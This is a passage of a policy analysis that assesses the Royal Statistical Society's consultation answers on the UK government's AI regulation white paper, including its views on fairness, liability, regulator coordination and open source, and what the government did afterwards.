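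The society's criticism is right, because the white paper's definition does not settle which kind of equality matters more. But the society proposed no measure of its own and did not say who should choose one. It was well placed to explain the choice to regulators, and it is disappointing that it did not. In its answer on legal responsibility, it usefully pointed out that courts will test the legal definitions of fairness and bias, and that the outcome will depend heavily on what information is available to people challenging their treatment. An applicant with only a rejection letter, for example, cannot draw up the table above.

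People can also find an algorithm unfair for reasons that comparing groups would not reveal. Spiegelhalter described an online "heart age" calculator that 2.9 million people used in three days. Many were annoyed when their result was above their real age, and thought it unfair that the calculator ignored exercise. The data came from GP records, which did not cover physical fitness.

The National Engineering Policy Centre was more concerned with who takes part in designing AI. Participants at one of its workshops wanted disadvantaged people to help shape the technology where possible, developers to collect data more inclusively, and someone to monitor and document unfairness. These measures are good ways to find out what people object to, but they would not remove the conflict shown in the table.

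### What the principles left out

The society thought the principles overlooked human dignity. It also wanted more foresight, to stop organisations deploying AI recklessly, and more attention to the ethics of AI's effects on groups and to how AI transforms whole sectors. Some of these points are hard to assess because the society gave them only a few sentences and no examples. It did not say what a dignity principle would forbid that the existing five would allow. On foresight, the government had already said in the white paper that it expected organisations to keep identifying risks throughout a system's life, and that it would watch for new ones itself.

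The point about interacting systems is stronger. When DSIT asked whether it had struck the right balance between innovation and risk, the society replied that the approach was "far too strongly focused" on self-contained consumer technology. It was more worried about less visible systems that interact with each other. For example, if two retailers each use software that sets prices based on the other's, prices might rise even though neither program is faulty. A regulator that applied the five principles to each program separately could easily miss the problem. The white paper did describe AI supply chains as complex and opaque, but mainly when discussing who should be liable.

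The other bodies had different priorities. The National Engineering Policy Centre wanted the principles backed by standards on fail-safe design and on verifying that a system behaves as specified. It also saw a strong argument for meaningful human control, such as letting a doctor refuse to use an AI tool in a particular case. The Academy of Medical Sciences thought the principles covered the main risks but wanted patients and the public to be active partners in deciding what AI is for. The Academy thought it was too early to judge the overall balance.

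The Academy and the IET also differed on how to weigh the benefits lost by not using AI. The Academy had heard that regulators should consider the risk to health of leaving a technology unused. The IET, objecting to the white paper's praise for AI in nuclear fusion, said safety-critical systems must meet accepted levels of safety "regardless of opportunity costs". These views are compatible if the IET's standard is a minimum and regulators consider the risk of non-use only for systems that meet it, but neither body said so.

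Many respondents wanted the principles to mention human rights. The UK government declined, for much the same reason it had given in the white paper, which was that regulators must already follow the law, including commitments to human rights. This argument is reasonable for rights that a regulator can enforce, but weaker for dignity, which the society had raised as an ethical idea. The government said its central risk assessment would monitor systemic risks and wider effects on society. Half of respondents thought the overall balance was right.

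### Legal responsibility and the Post Office

DSIT also asked whether existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively. The society answered that good law needs suitable processes to uphold it, and gave the example of the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran the branches of offences such as theft and false accounting. The High Court found in 2019 that faults in the software could have caused such shortfalls.

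Horizon, which was not AI, is a good example of what can happen when institutions trust a computer more than the people it affects. It does not fit the society's argument perfectly, because a legal rule was part of the problem. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and branch managers had little access to such evidence. The case also supports the engineers' point that people may need protection from computer-driven decisions whether or not AI is involved.

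The IET went further than the society and asked for new legislation. It argued that when a person operates a machine carelessly, the victim can often hold that person to account, but someone overseeing an AI system may not have been negligent. The Academy of Medical Sciences wanted more clarity about liability and noted that there was little case law.

Most of those who answered disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively, but they were divided on who should be liable. In March 2023, the UK government had said it was too soon to decide. By February 2024, it accepted that regulating AI only by its use might not hold the developers of highly capable general-purpose models properly to account. It said it was exploring obligations for those developers, including licences and permits before release.

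## Did the society trust regulators and government to apply the principles?

The society was concerned about the lack of agreed evaluation methods and also about the white paper's plan to divide responsibility for AI among existing regulators. It wrote that this approach "does not meet the scale of the challenge" and would not help businesses. AI changes so fast that some regulators will inevitably lag behind others, which makes it hard to keep the system consistent. The society wanted central leadership to provide a clear framework for every sector.

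Suppose a firm sells recruitment software to banks and hospitals. The data protection regulator updates its AI guidance this year, but the equality regulator doesn't update its own for another three years. Until then, the firm has to follow one set of guidance written for current models and another written for older ones, even if the regulators agree on every principle.

The society did not ask for a single AI regulator. It thought sector regulators "ought to be able to apply principles" if they had leadership, support from the central functions and access to the right expertise. Its criticism was aimed at the arrangements above the regulators. It never defined "leadership", although it used the word in its answers to questions 7, 8, 10, 14 and 18. It suggested that the AI Council (a group of outside advisers) and the Foundation Model Taskforce could work with industry and the professions,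 but did not say who would settle a disagreement between two regulators.

### The duty to have due regard

DSIT asked whether a legal duty to have due regard to the five principles would strengthen regulators' mandates. The society answered with Onora O'Neill's test of trustworthiness, under which a regulator should be honest, competent and reliable, but it neither endorsed nor rejected the duty. It assumed regulators would be honest and thought central support could help with competence. It considered reliability harder, because reliability depends on an ethical commitment that shows only in difficult cases, where systems are complex and there is money at stake.

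For example, a regulator might discover that a profitable pricing model used by the largest firms in its sector overcharges one group of customers. The regulator would have to consider fairness under the duty as the government described it, but it could meet that duty by writing an internal memo and leaving the prices alone, which would fail O'Neill's test. The society was right that the framework did not clearly secure a commitment to act in cases like this.

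The society proposed audits of high-risk projects and scrutiny by Parliament, but did not say who would do the audits or which projects would count as high-risk. It also admitted that select committees, the groups of members who examine government policy, would need much more expertise. It offered to help, and later offered Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the Commons science committee, the support of its AI task force (Royal Statistical Society, 2024).

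Both proposals would work better with a legal duty, since auditors and committees need a standard to hold regulators to. The society seems to have partly accepted this, because it described Parliament as well suited to holding regulators accountable for the duty, but it could have simply answered yes to the question.

Among the other bodies, the IET called the duty on regulators necessary to ensure that they took the principles seriously, though it wanted exemptions where there was already evidence of careful use. The Academy of Medical Sciences called the duty necessary in health, but doubted that regulators such as the medicines agency had the staff and technical skill to carry it out. The National Engineering Policy Centre thought the duty might make little practical difference, because regulators needed guidance on AI and would probably adopt the principles anyway. It also thought a duty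 would be hard to apply until regulators had written guidance for their own fields.

These answers differ mainly on why a regulator might fail to act. A duty helps if a regulator is unwilling to act, but does little if the regulator has nobody who understands the technology. Events partly supported the engineers' view, because by February 2024 the competition regulator had reviewed foundation models and the data protection regulator had updated its guidance on fairness, both without a duty. But the society was worried about the regulators that would lag, and these two examples do not show that the others would act promptly.

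Most respondents supported the duty, according to the UK government. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and around a third wanted further legal measures, such as stronger powers to investigate AI. Ministers still expected to introduce the duty eventually, but said they would not rush. They planned first to read the AI strategies they had asked a number of regulators to publish by 30 April 2024.

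### Central functions and oversight

The society thought all the proposed central functions would be useful, and nearly all respondents agreed. The IET wanted to know who would deliver them and how the government would pay for them. The National Engineering Policy Centre called them helpful but insufficient, because individual regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept and what evidence to demand before approving a system. The society suggested an overarching framework, supported by professional networks, to prevent contradictory guidance. The Academy of Medical Sciences expected the problem to be hard to solve under the government's design, but thought the central function was best placed to find and resolve duplication.

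The society doubted whether the government could do the work. The government had set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise on data and AI. According to the society, the government had intended CDEI to do some of this work, but it "has not been able to deliver that role". The society concluded that the task was much harder than anyone had expected, that government was "deficient" at oversight, and that a new approach was needed.

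The society gave no details of what had gone wrong, and the record of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was better than the criticism suggests. CDEI published a collection of real examples of AI assurance in June 2023, and many respondents praised its work in that area. But these were tools for organisations using AI, and producing them is a different job from keeping regulators consistent.

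Another possible explanation for the failure is that CDEI lacked authority rather than ability, since it was an advisory body and could not make a regulator do anything. If so, the government risked repeating the mistake, because it set up the new central function as a team within DSIT and gave it no power over regulators. In February 2024 the government renamed CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and described its role as developing tools and techniques, but did not mention oversight.

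The society was in a small minority on this question. Nearly all respondents thought regulators were best placed to apply the principles and government to oversee them, and the Academy of Medical Sciences simply answered yes. The society did not make what may be the best argument for its view, that the ministers who would oversee the rules were also responsible for promoting the AI industry.

The IET shared the society's worry about contradictory guidance and added that some industries might have no obvious regulator. Its proposal was much more specific than the society's. It wanted a new body to coordinate guidance and punish misuse, and suggested placing it within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law. The HSE already has inspectors and a reputation for impartiality, but its expertise is better suited to warehouse robots than to credit models. It may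 also have needed help itself, since a Fellow consulted by the National Engineering Policy Centre had spoken to many regulators, "especially the HSE", and found a clear need for guidance on AI.

### Finding the experts

DSIT proposed a pooled team of AI experts that all regulators could call on. The society called this pragmatic but doubted that the government could staff it well, because people with the right skills would be in enormous demand. The National Engineering Policy Centre also said that regulators compete with industry for a small number of specialists, and that organisations often have only a few people who understand autonomous systems. The Centre took no position on the team, but wanted regulators to work together more, which they were not required to do. The Academy of Medical Sciences wanted the team to include lawyers, economists, social scientists and patients as well as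 AI experts.

Sharing experts makes sense when they are scarce, and most respondents favoured the pooled team. The UK government nevertheless replaced it with a £10 million fund for regulators to develop their own skills and tools. It said regulators had asked for support within their own fields that respected their independence. The fund was a reasonable response to that request, but it did not address the society's concern, because regulators that recruit separately have to compete with each other as well as with industry.

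The £10 million was also a small sum to share among all the regulators. Assuming, roughly, that a specialist costs £100,000 a year in pay and overheads, it would pay for 20 people for five years.

The society was probably too pessimistic about recruitment, at least by central government. The number of people working on AI policy and safety in DSIT rose from about 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of the year. AISI alone had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to the AI minister's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). A well-funded pooled team might therefore have been possible. It is harder to say whether a team doing less glamorous work, such as checking credit models, would have recruited as successfully as AISI.

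### Checking the regulators and the framework

In its final comments, the society asked who would oversee regulators' own use of AI, for example to monitor firms or assess risks. The question matters partly for statistical reasons. A regulator might be responsible for two groups of 500 firms, with 10% of the firms in each group breaking the rules. If it had inspected 80 firms in the first group and 20 in the second, it might have found eight offenders in the first and two in the second. A program that allocated inspections in proportion to the offenders found would then send four times as many inspectors to the first group, although the rate of offending is the same in both. Dividing the number of offenders by the number of inspections would correct this, but somebody has to check whether the program does so.

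The society gave no example in 2023 of a regulator falling short, though it knew of a good one in Ofqual, the qualifications regulator, which tried to use an algorithm to assign grades when the pandemic prevented exams. The Royal Statistical Society's *Post-election briefing*, from 2024, recounts how Ofqual published the details only on results day. Experts, including the society's own, then found that the algorithm was not robust enough, and Ofqual dropped it. The society proposed a public register of complex algorithms and AI tools in the public sector, with published risk assessments for those that directly affect citizens. The register would be a better check on regulators than Parliament, which the society suggested in 2023 but said lacked the necessary technical support, skills and structures.

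DSIT also asked how to evaluate the framework. Most respondents approved of DSIT's plans, but the society said it was unclear what the approach was, and even less clear that it would catch problems early. To measure the framework's impact, the society recommended "a serious academic project" funded through one of two research councils. This is a surprisingly thin answer from statisticians, because it doesn't say what to compare the framework with, which is the hard part. AI use was growing anyway, so a rise in investment or complaints after 2023 would not show the framework's effect. Researchers could have recorded conditions in each sector beforehand, then compared regulators that applied the principles early with those that applied them late, although these groups would also differ in other ways.

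The Academy of Medical Sciences wanted the government to define each principle in measurable terms, and to develop ways to measure success, before the framework took effect. It also warned that the number of regulators would make evaluation difficult. Some of its suggested indicators, such as the number of algorithms developed in Britain, would be weak measures of the framework's effect, but it also proposed looking at health outcomes. The IET pointed out that compliance shows only that people are following a process, and wanted evidence of innovation and well-managed risks. The government promised to consult on its measures and data sources in spring 2024.

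### The case for open source

The society believed the government's AI bodies could not identify opportunities and risks without help from the professions. As evidence, it cited its own 2021 request for investment in open source software. It argued that this was "precisely the resource that has been required to develop large language models", whose importance the government had recognised only later.

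This argument is weak. Developers of language models rely on open source tools, but they also need huge amounts of computing power and data, and people who know how to use them. British developers could already download most of the tools for free. The society also did not say that it had warned anyone about language models in 2021, by which time OpenAI had already released GPT-3. Asking for more of something that later proved useful does not show that the society foresaw what people would do with it. The general point that officials should consult specialists is sensible without this example.

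The society proposed a modest unit whose developers would contribute to open source projects of strategic importance to Britain, offer internships, and support other users through training and shared knowledge. It called for a larger version in *The RSS launches its manifesto for the 2024 general election*, which requested £250 million for open source development. According to the society's briefing, the money would be spread over the next parliament and would support the unit, pay for software and create a fund for projects outside government, modelled on Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and Prototype Fund. The Royal Statistical Society (2024) sent the briefing to the new science secretary in August.

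The society made the request because it thought open source would help British companies compete with large foreign firms and would let outsiders examine AI systems for bias and other harms. The second reason is more convincing, because £250 million over a five-year parliament is £50 million a year, which could maintain important tools but could not finance serious rivals to the largest AI companies. The society did say the money should not go on things that already existed or that companies could easily build themselves.

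On security, the society replied to critics that the risks of open source AI were a reason for careful regulation, and that people could also abuse closed models, where it would be harder to see. It is doubtful that abuse would be harder to see, because a company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch how customers use it. The company can also cut customers off, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy.

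### What the government did

The UK government kept the white paper's basic design in its reply of February 2024. It published guidance for regulators, recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors and promised a steering committee of officials and regulators by the spring. It also appointed a lead minister for AI in every department and began to review gaps in regulators' powers. These measures addressed some of the society's concerns about coordination, but they gave nobody authority over the regulators.

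Andrew Garrett, the society's president, welcomed the reply in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*. He praised the request for regulators to publish their plans, called for consistency among them, and urged AISI to listen to statisticians and data scientists. His statement was much warmer than the 2023 submission and did not mention the duty, the £10 million or the government's fitness to provide oversight. In the same collection, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey criticised the lack of urgency and predicted that legal obligations on AI providers were "a couple of years" away.

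In September 2026 Britain still had no general AI statute and relied on existing laws and regulators, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The proposed duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles had not become law either. A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that July and moved responsibility for AI to the centre of government, as the Institute for Government described. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attended cabinet.

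In a letter to Narayan on 3 August, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), the Royal Statistical Society's chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, supported "the broad logic" of regulation by sector, a more favourable judgement than the society's in 2023. She was concerned that the framework had developed faster than regulators' ability to evaluate AI. She asked for clear responsibility for gaps in regulation, powers to require evidence about high-risk systems, and more statistical expertise within regulators. These requests echoed the society's July paper and are easier to act on than a call for leadership. The letter did not mention open source.

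The government has made some progress on responsibility. In October, Narayan told Parliament that an AI taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance was leading the wider work and reporting directly to the prime minister. He did not say that it would decide which regulator should cover a neglected use of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for something stronger, an AI law and a new oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

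The government's progress towards new powers over AI has been confused. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). But in mid-October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). By December, ministers were putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, and hoped to secure that agreement through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, because Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it acted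 alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

Reynolds's argument is about the few companies that build the most advanced models. It is a much weaker objection to the society's request, which would let a financial regulator, for example, ask a British lender for evidence that its credit model works.

The least progress has been on expertise. Cumbers wrote that many regulators still lacked the specialists to evaluate AI, two and a half years after the government announced the £10 million fund, though she cited no survey. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed inspectors to enforce them. His written statement the same day included plans to strengthen government cyber defences and respond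 to incidents caused by AI agents, but no new money for the sector regulators.
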